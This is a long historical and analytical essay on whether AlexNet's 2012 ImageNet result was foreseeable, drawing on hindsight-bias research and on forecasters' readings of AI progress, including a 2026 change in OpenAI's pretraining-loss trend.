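LeCun (2009) wrote in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, the slides for a talk that July, that "supervised ConvNets don't work with few labeled samples". He had pioneered these networks. Only weeks earlier, ImageNet's builders had presented 3.2 million labelled pictures, so anyone who put the two together could have expected convolutional networks to do well on ImageNet. But LeCun, like Hinton, was then trying to get round the shortage of labels by learning from unlabelled images first.

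Vision researchers knew about convolutional networks but associated them with handwriting. Malik's slides *Solved, Half-Solved and Unsolved Problems in Visual Recognition*, dated 10 May 2011, listed LeCun's networks under digit recognition, with error rates as low as 0.4%. For finding objects in photographs, Malik recommended a linear support vector machine trained on HOG features, a hand-designed description of edge directions similar to SIFT. He didn't list neural networks among the current methods for that task, though he didn't rule them out.

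LeCun met stronger resistance early in 2012. According to the prologue that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the leading vision conference rejected a paper of his because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In his letter to the conference, which circulated online at the time, LeCun instead said that he was withdrawing the paper after poor reviews, and complained that the reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. The episode is good evidence that a few reviewers were hostile, but the same conference accepted IDSIA's paper on averaged convolutional networks that year.

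The neglect was partly mutual. A contributor to *Deep Learning 2012* (2012), a page of posts on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, saw neural networks spreading through language processing. The contributor also wrote that labelling every pixel of a photograph with an object class, a common vision task, had "not received much attention from the deep learning community".

The most revealing document is the Toronto group's own July 2012 preprint on dropout, a way to prevent overfitting. It reported that a convolutional network's top guess was wrong on 42.4% of the 2010 ImageNet test images, compared with 45.7% for the best published result. AlexNet later reached 37.5%, so about two-fifths of its eventual improvement on those images was public three months before the contest result. Many vision researchers may never have seen the preprint, since its main subject was dropout and ImageNet was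 one of several tests. But the Toronto group knew before entering the contest that it had a record-breaking method.

Two long-range forecasts implied dramatic progress within a few decades, but neither covered which method would win an image contest or when. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted, from trends in computing, that cheap machines would have enough processing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, repeated his estimate for human-level AI, a probability distribution with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025.

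### Karpathy's post and the Toronto team's predictions

On 22 October 2012, ten days after the workshop in Florence, Andrej Karpathy published a gloomy blog post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), which argued that the field still had a very long way to go. He was a doctoral student at Stanford, where Li's group was based, so he had probably heard about AlexNet, though he didn't mention it.

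Karpathy's example was a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale. To get the joke, a viewer has to know that the foot will raise the reading and that the man can't see Obama doing it. The viewer must also know that people worry about their weight, and that the bystanders are laughing because they foresee the man's confusion. Some of the people also appear in mirrors. Karpathy compared all this with the tests that vision researchers were using, including ImageNet, and called the work "specific, disconnected, and only half works".

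Karpathy's post was about understanding a scene, and a program could name the objects in 85% of ImageNet's pictures without understanding any of the scenes. He also gave no date that later events could prove wrong. The post therefore doesn't prove that an expert failed to notice a revolution that had already begun, though it is easy to misuse that way.

Karpathy had heard people say that much more data and a few improvements to the learning algorithm would be enough, but he doubted it. He thought that crucial pieces were missing and that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. Systems trained largely on text and images, without bodies, can now explain jokes like the one in his post. He was closer to right in expecting that getting the right training data would be a central problem. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, reviewed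 the field's progress twelve years after the post.

The Toronto team was more optimistic. In the paper they presented that December, Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Hinton told Markoff much the same in November. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three, although the contest's training set had hardly grown. The team's later epilogue attributes the improvement to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances". The team had correctly predicted that results would improve, but had left out much of the work this would take.

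Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton were more cautious about how close their network was to human vision. Their 2012 paper put it "many orders of magnitude" short of the part of the brain that recognises objects, presumably in size. Yet their 2017 epilogue described networks as close to human accuracy on still photographs, which few readers of the 2012 paper would have expected so soon.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" predicted that unsupervised pre-training would help, especially if computing power grew much faster than the supply of labels. That prediction is hard to judge. Pre-training proved unnecessary for the ImageNet contest in the next few years, but later language models learned from unlabelled text under roughly those conditions.

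### Recollections of doubt

Malik's best-known account of his own views is his 2017 introduction to the reprint of the AlexNet paper. He described himself as one of the sceptics who did not believe neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. He recalled telling Hinton that vision researchers would want results on the real-world datasets they used themselves, because they regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toys. His slides from May 2011 fit this memory well. Malik also likes to think the conversation helped to inspire AlexNet, which is harder to check because it is a claim about someone else's motives. In Hsu's account, Sutskever was the one who thought they should do it, but both accounts could be true.

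Malik was in the room in Florence too, and he remembers a less triumphant scene than the one in *Genius Makers*. Everyone was impressed, but people debated how widely the result would apply, and they had good reasons to wait before changing methods. They wondered whether the method could also locate objects within a picture and whether other groups could reproduce it. Some asked what guaranteed that training would end in a good solution. Sceptics and believers both went home to find out, and within a year or two the answers were clear.

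Li had doubts about her own project, ImageNet. In her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, she writes that two years of small gains by familiar algorithms made her wonder whether it had been a losing bet, "too much for most algorithms to handle". The fall in entries and the small gain in 2011 support her doubts.

When the 2012 ImageNet result came in, Fei-Fei Li was incredulous, because "most of us" thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact encased in glass". Her remark is more plausible if "us" means people who worked on recognising objects in photographs than if it means everyone around her. Researchers at Google and at Stanford, her own university, had already tried a very large neural network on ImageNet.

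The Toronto team used the strongest wording. In their 2017 prologue, they claimed that most vision researchers had assumed showing labelled examples to a neural network would "never" solve object recognition. Malik's recollection is milder, and his slides contain no such judgment.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Zachary Lipton remembers starting graduate school just before deep learning took over. Practitioners in vision and data mining used to say that one great hand-made feature was worth far more than any difference between learning algorithms. Someone who believed that had little reason to get excited about a new algorithm, which helps explain the doubt. But the saying also implied that a program able to find great features by itself, as AlexNet later did, would be extremely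 valuable.

### Who was surprised

Speech researchers had the least reason for surprise, because deep networks had beaten their older systems on one task after another and were already in products. They had been surprised earlier. Hinton was surprised by the quality of his group's speech results in 2009, according to Understanding AI. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview transcript for a history of AI at Edinburgh University, he remembers the networks of 2009 as "only slightly better" than the existing technology. That memory matches the published TIMIT result.

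Neural-network researchers expected their methods to win eventually, and many were surprised mainly by how it happened. In slides for a workshop eight months after AlexNet's results were presented in Florence, LeCun (2013) listed a series of revolutions that included convolutional networks for handwriting recognition in the late 1980s and deep networks for speech recognition in 2010. Under object recognition, he listed networks with an unsupervised training stage in 2009 and 2010 and purely supervised ones in 2012. For him, AlexNet was an important entry in a long list, and it was new because training on labels alone had been enough.

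Supporters of neural networks were confident in the method but poor at predicting when it would succeed. Hinton recalls in the Edinburgh interview that, as a student in the 1970s, he kept promising his supervisor he would switch to symbolic AI if neural networks didn't work within six months, and then needing another six. He adds that it was lucky he never told his supervisor it would take 50 years. The story has probably been embellished in retelling, but it describes a man who correctly believed neural networks would work and misjudged for decades how long they would take.

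Vision researchers were surprised, mostly by the size of the gap. Hardly any of them had tried a deep network on ImageNet, but some had seen IDSIA's paper at their own conference in June, and a few had read the dropout preprint.

People further from the work were even more surprised, and for longer. A reader who commented on the Understanding AI article had spent over 30 years in symbolic AI and never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters. The article's author remembers a lecture at Princeton in autumn 2008 that left him thinking of neural networks as a backwater. Two people's recollections, both written in 2024, are weak evidence of what their groups thought at the time. A September 2012 survey asking vision researchers what error rate they expected the winner to have would be far better evidence than any of these memories, but nobody seems to have conducted one.

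### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students 150-word descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same description with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

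The table gives the average estimates of English-speaking students in Jerusalem for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Told no outcome | Told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British had won, so three of the four groups were misinformed, but their estimates still shifted. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six tests with four events. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

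A rise of ten points means more for an unlikely outcome than for a likely one, so Fischhoff also compared odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the British victory:

Odds without the outcome: 0.338 / 0.662 = 0.51

Odds with the outcome: 0.572 / 0.428 = 1.34

Ratio: 1.34 / 0.51 = 2.6

Over all 24 comparisons the ratio averaged about 2, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

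Some upward revision can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and two are blue, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the chance of blue on the sixth draw is 4/7, or about 57%, because the fifth draw is evidence about the mix. AlexNet's win was likewise a good reason to think better of deep networks from then on, but it could not add to the evidence that people had in September 2012.

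Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether people could ignore an outcome they already knew. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others who hadn't learned the outcome had known.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they remembered them as closer to what had happened than they really were.

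### Judging scientific results after the fact

A 1977 experiment on scientific findings is closer to the case of AlexNet. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff were interested in the complaint that a study was unnecessary because its results were predictable. They had people read descriptions of experiments, telling one group the result and asking the other to consider the possible results as hypothetical. Those who were told the result found it less surprising and were more confident that it would replicate.

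*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated both classic designs with large samples. It expressed the effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The figures here come from a database of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research. For the repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 participants, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* gives d = 0.60. If answers follow a bell curve, this means about 73% of the people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. Fischhoff had found slightly over 70% in his first experiment. For the judgements of scientific results, with 608 participants, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives d = 0.40, or about 66% on the same assumption.

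The record isn't uniformly positive. FORRT also lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper, from 2024 and 2025, both of which combined it with a study of depressive symptoms. A wider survey points to a real but modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. With groups of equal size, this converts to

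d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

The effect also varied with how familiar people were with the task, and almanac-style trivia questions could make it unusually large.

A more recent experiment suggests that people may be able to recover their earlier uncertainty. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of about 59%. When the researchers then asked them to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, close to that of people who had given foresight judgements first. Part of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the question, which is more encouraging than the result of Fischhoff's second experiment.

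### How AlexNet came to look inevitable

None of these experiments was about the history of AI. Fischhoff's participants were students who had no stake in the Gurkha war and spent half an hour on a questionnaire, whereas Malik and Li were experts recalling the most important result of their careers after years of discussing it. The experiments make it plausible that memories like theirs are biased, but they did not measure that bias.

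Suppose a vision researcher in September 2012 would have given a neural network a 20% chance of winning that year's contest, or odds of 0.25. If knowing the outcome doubles those odds, as it did on average in Fischhoff's experiments, they become 0.5, and the researcher later remembers the chance as about 33%. That is a noticeable distortion, but it is still far from certainty. Only about 2% of Fischhoff's participants assigned a 100% probability to the outcome they had been told about.

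Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important, and this may matter more for history. Students read that British officers in the Gurkha war "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed that the British had won could see this lesson as a key to the victory, and they rated its importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1, about the same as students who had been told nothing about the outcome.

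Hindsight also makes AlexNet's forerunners, such as IDSIA's traffic-sign win and the Switchboard experiments, look like clear signals of deep learning's later success. In 2011 they competed for attention with improved Fisher vectors, which had helped win that year's ImageNet contest, and with unsupervised pre-training, which the neural-network researchers themselves backed. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney on how historians make an existing order seem inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A list of precursors can make deep learning's success seem inevitable in the same way, even when every item is true.

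Fischhoff returned to the subject in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), where he describes the danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who think they would have known all along underestimate how much they have to learn.

### Why "nobody saw it coming" can also mislead

Hindsight bias has separate parts that can move in opposite directions, so it is compatible with the popular claim that nobody expected AlexNet. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes a study in which people rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an outcome was, before and after learning it. Afterwards, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable, but their memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the outcome. The same person can therefore remember their expectation as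 more accurate than it was and still insist that nobody could have known.

These experiments leave out people's motives for telling a story a certain way. A sceptic who missed the rise of neural networks looks less foolish if everyone else missed it too, and a pioneer looks braver if everyone doubted. Both benefit from the claim that nobody saw it coming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Journalists benefit too, since a surprise makes a better article. People can also still be surprised long after the event. Ten years after the contest, LeCun told VentureBeat that the progress of the previous four or five years had been "astonishing".

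Memories of private doubt deserve more trust than claims about the whole field. People tend to remember their own predictions as closer to the outcome than they were, so Malik's memory of having been a sceptic goes against the usual bias, and his slides from 2011 support it. Li's fear that ImageNet had failed is consistent with the contest's records, although a memoirist has reasons to dwell on the low point before a triumph. Anyone who says "nobody expected it" would need to know what hundreds of other people thought, and the dropout preprint is enough to refute the claim as it stands. A more defensible version is that few vision researchers expected a neural network to win in 2012, and probably even fewer expected it to win by ten points.

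## What forecasters conclude from 2012

Hardly anyone forecast AlexNet's ten-point win, but AI forecasters have used it ever since as evidence about what comes next. Some conclude that breakthroughs arrive without warning. Others conclude that progress follows data and computing power closely enough to extrapolate, or that people should distrust what most experts currently believe. How convincing each lesson seems depends a good deal on what the retelling leaves out.

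### Surprise, scale and stubbornness

The idea that breakthroughs arrive without warning is the closest to the 2012 story. The two AI cases in AI Impacts' collection of sudden jumps in technology give it little support. AlexNet's jump was worth well under ten years of progress at the previous rate, and the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Chess is the better test because it has more than thirty years of results, while the ImageNet contest had only two before AlexNet.

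Extrapolation has more followers among AI companies. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2024 that the leading labs believe progress comes from training huge models on vast datasets, and that technology companies were leasing entire nuclear power plants to run the computers. He called this "a straightforward application of the lessons of AlexNet". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued more generally in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition as well as the replacement of SIFT by deep networks, so his argument depends much less on a single contest.

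To extrapolate from computing power, a forecaster must predict how much computing power people will use and then how much better the results will be. Charts such as OpenAI's and Sevilla and colleagues' help only with the first prediction. AlexNet's training compute was close to the trend, but its error rate was far below the trend for error rates, so even a perfect forecast of the compute used in 2012 would not have predicted the drop in errors.

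Lee wondered whether the lesson of AlexNet was the opposite, "that it's a mistake to become too wedded to conventional wisdom". He saw "at least a chance" that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, would begin to fail within a few years. The field would then need "stubborn nonconformists" again. This is hard to use as a forecast because it says that the consensus may be wrong but not where. Even two of Lee's three heroes weren't counting on neural networks. Huang hoped that scientists would use Nvidia's chips for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and Li's team was "hardly thinking about neural networks at all".

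### How the omissions bias the lessons

To someone who knows only the ImageNet contest, AlexNet looks like a sudden jump after two years of modest results from support vector machines. The speech results of 2011 made a good result on images a reasonable bet, so leaving them out makes AlexNet look less predictable than it was. The omission also strengthens Lee's lesson, because it makes neural networks look like something only a few outsiders believed in, when Microsoft and Google were already putting them into products.

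Leaving out the earlier wins by IDSIA, a Swiss lab, can mislead forecasters in two ways. AlexNet then seems to be the first evidence that deep networks could beat older methods on images, so its success looks harder to foresee. The omission also hides that IDSIA's wins failed to convince most vision researchers. A forecaster who learned from a story in which the first good result wins over the whole field would expect later breakthroughs to spread too quickly.

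Leaving out the decades of incremental work makes the change look sudden and extrapolation look safer than it is. If AlexNet had been just a larger version of LeCun's old network, which is close to Lee's description, computing power would explain nearly everything and forecasters could predict AI progress from hardware prices. AlexNet also needed rectified units, augmentation and dropout. In Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit reader, newer methods removed more mistakes than training on seven times as much data. The timing of such ideas is hard to predict, and researchers left rectified units largely unused for forty years.

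Datasets also grow through people's work, which a retelling can hide if it leaves out the dataset builders. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to isolate data's contribution to progress in language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newer collections came from wider searches of the web and better ways of selecting and cleaning the text, work that a chart of computing power doesn't show.

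Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, only about twenty times as many as AlexNet, and they scored the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. The ratio they found may be different for the biggest models. Still, a forecaster who tracks only chips would miss a large part of the progress they measured.

ImageNet was also one of the few advance signs that anyone could have counted. It grew to millions of images within two years, and other researchers could see it growing. Leaving it out omits a clue about timing, though a weak one, since two contests passed before anyone entered a deep network.

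### A forecast from early 2012

Suppose that in early 2012 a forecaster wants to predict the winning top-5 error in that autumn's ImageNet contest. The simplest method is to assume that the last year's improvement will repeat itself:

25.8 − (28.2 − 25.8) = 23.4%

Assuming the same proportional improvement gives 23.6%, which is hardly different. A second forecaster has read the Switchboard paper, in which a deep network cut the error on telephone speech by about a third, and expects somebody to do the same for photographs:

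25.8 × (18.5 / 27.4) = 17.4%

AlexNet's error without extra training data was 16.4%. The first forecaster is wrong by seven points and the second by only one.

Knowing about speech would not have been enough, because the second forecaster also had to pick Switchboard, and nothing in early 2012 marked it as the right comparison. The table shows the same calculation for seven results from before the contest. Each forecast multiplies 25.8% by the share of errors that remained when a neural network replaced the best earlier or rival method.

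| Earlier result | Relative error reduction | Forecast for ImageNet in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT speech sounds, 2009 | 6% | 24.3% |
| Bing voice search, 2010 | 16% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, January 2011 | 4% | 24.7% |
| Traffic-sign final, 2011, against the best entry without a neural network | 86% | 3.6% |
| Switchboard telephone speech, 2011 | 32% | 17.4% |
| Google and Stanford's network on ImageNet, first released December 2011 | 7% | 24.0% |
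| CIFAR-10 photographs, February 2012 | 39% | 15.6% |

The forecasts range from 3.6% to 24.7%, with a median of 21.7%. A forecaster who chose the median would have been wrong by more than five percentage points, only slightly better than one who ignored speech recognition. The forecast based on the Google and Stanford network, 24.0%, is worse than the straight-line forecast of 23.4%, even though that network looks like the most relevant comparison because it used ImageNet photographs.

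The second forecaster also had to guess that somebody would enter a deep network that year. Nobody had in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. If Krizhevsky and his colleagues had not entered, the winning error would have been 26.2%. The forecast of 17.4% would then have been almost nine points off, and the straight-line forecast would have looked fairly good.

Say the forecaster put the chance of such an entry at one in four. Weighting the two forecasts accordingly gives

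0.25 × 17.4 + 0.75 × 23.4 = 21.9%

This average describes an outcome that the forecaster considers unlikely. A more useful forecast would have included both numbers, about 23% if every team used the older methods and about 17% if somebody brought a deep network, together with the one-in-four chance. People would then also have known to find out who was planning to enter and with what methods.

### Direction, size, date and consequences

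By early 2012 the direction of progress was fairly easy to predict. Deep networks had improved on older methods in speech recognition and on several kinds of image, so they were likely to do well on larger photographs eventually.

The size of the improvement was much harder to predict, as the spread in the table suggests. Even a vision researcher who read the Toronto group's dropout preprint in July 2012 would probably have expected too little, because the improvement it reported on the 2010 test images was only about two-fifths of what AlexNet later achieved on them.

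The date depended on a few people's decisions. Krizhevsky already had the software, and Sutskever thought they should try it on ImageNet. Somebody else might have done the same a year or two later, but no forecaster could have predicted from a trend line that it would happen in September 2012.

Predicting the consequences was harder still, even for people with money at stake. A forecaster could have predicted AlexNet's error rate exactly without knowing to buy Nvidia shares. Downloads of CUDA, the Nvidia software that made AlexNet's training practical, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI. In 2012 investors valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion. By late 2024 it was worth more than $3 trillion, mainly because of demand for chips to train neural networks. Anyone who had foreseen that in 2012 could have made about 300 times their money.

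The claim that breakthroughs come without warning therefore fits AlexNet's date and consequences much better than its direction. Extrapolation works better for predicting direction and how much computing power people will use.

### Precursors chosen with hindsight

Adding the missing precursors corrects the story of overnight success in 2012, but it can also make forecasting look easier than it is, because writers choose those precursors already knowing which approach succeeded.

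Suppose ten of a hundred promising lines of research go on to transform their field. All ten have early successes, and so do half of the other ninety. A historian who studies only the ten winners will find early successes every time and may conclude that the signs were clear. But 55 lines had early successes, so a forecaster who predicts that all of them will transform their field will be wrong about more than four in five. Early success is still useful evidence, since it raises the chance from 10% to 18%, but the outcome remains far from obvious.

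The same problem affects the advice to distrust conventional wisdom. Lee tells the story of three people who ignored their critics and turned out to be right, but few people write about those who did the same and were wrong. The mentor who thought Li had taken ImageNet too far also told her, "The trick is to grow with your field," which may have been good advice for most young professors even though it was bad advice for Li.

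A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcome was known, such as MIT Technology Review's ten breakthrough technologies of 2013. Deep learning was on that list, and a researcher could check how many of the other nine proved as important as the magazine expected. One year's list is too short to give a reliable success rate, but the magazine has published many.

### Faster-falling pretraining loss in 2026

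Forecasters had a new bend in a trend to interpret in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for how well OpenAI's successive language models predict text. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss is

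L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that gives the correct tokens higher probabilities has a lower loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. At 0.76 the figure is about 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. A line with one bend, fitted to the models' losses, falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By the method AI Impacts used for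 AlexNet, this drop came about four and a half years early, within AlexNet's range of three to six years.

The baseline is better than the ImageNet contest's two results, but 13 models is still a small number, and the fast period had lasted less than ten months. The estimate also depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster. AI Impacts has an extreme example of this problem. If one assumes linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, leaves no such jumps.

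The starting date matters even more. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That drop of 0.08 is nearly as large as the fitted line's whole decline of less than 0.09 from 2022 through 2025. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, between four months and a year after GPT-3.5, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one counts. The loss was therefore falling by 0.08 to 0.24 a year at the time, a range that includes the pace of 2026. Starting a chart with GPT-4 would make the acceleration look much greater than sevenfold, while starting with GPT-3.5 and showing each step separately makes the trend look more like fast progress, a long pause and fast progress again.

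Some of the pause may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to guess, so the loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected chart would then hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later bend. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts it, though OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

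Evidence from other tasks is mixed. According to Techkoll, two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no bend at the matching time. METR's researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, by April, in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI compared curves by how well each predicted results that it had held back, which is a good safeguard against seeing a bend that isn't there.

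Another company's models provide something closer to an independent test. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with the loss curve of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's curve is a reason to think the long pause was mostly specific to OpenAI.

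gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the bend is mostly a backlog clearing. Something similar may have happened at ImageNet in 2012, when several years of progress in other fields showed up in a single contest. A backlog doesn't rule out a lasting change, though, because the ImageNet error rate kept falling quickly for years after AlexNet.

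One company can also change the trend for the whole field. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at the best score in the field could mistake the same change at two companies for two separate accelerations, and expect a third.

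These figures also allow a first check of Lee's warning about scaling. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so pretraining at that company did stall for a while. The models kept improving by other means. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that had about the same loss but a capability score of 149 instead of 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lee was right that progress might come to depend on something other than ever larger pretraining. But the new approach came from a leading lab rather than from ignored outsiders, and pretraining then picked up again. If OpenAI had failed to scale up, as gw argues, the pause wasn't evidence against scaling laws.

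Even if forecasters extrapolated the loss correctly, they would not know which abilities would follow. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but it linked that loss to the ability only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now predicted that further transformative abilities will appear at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate since February 2026, or in almost three years at the earlier rate.
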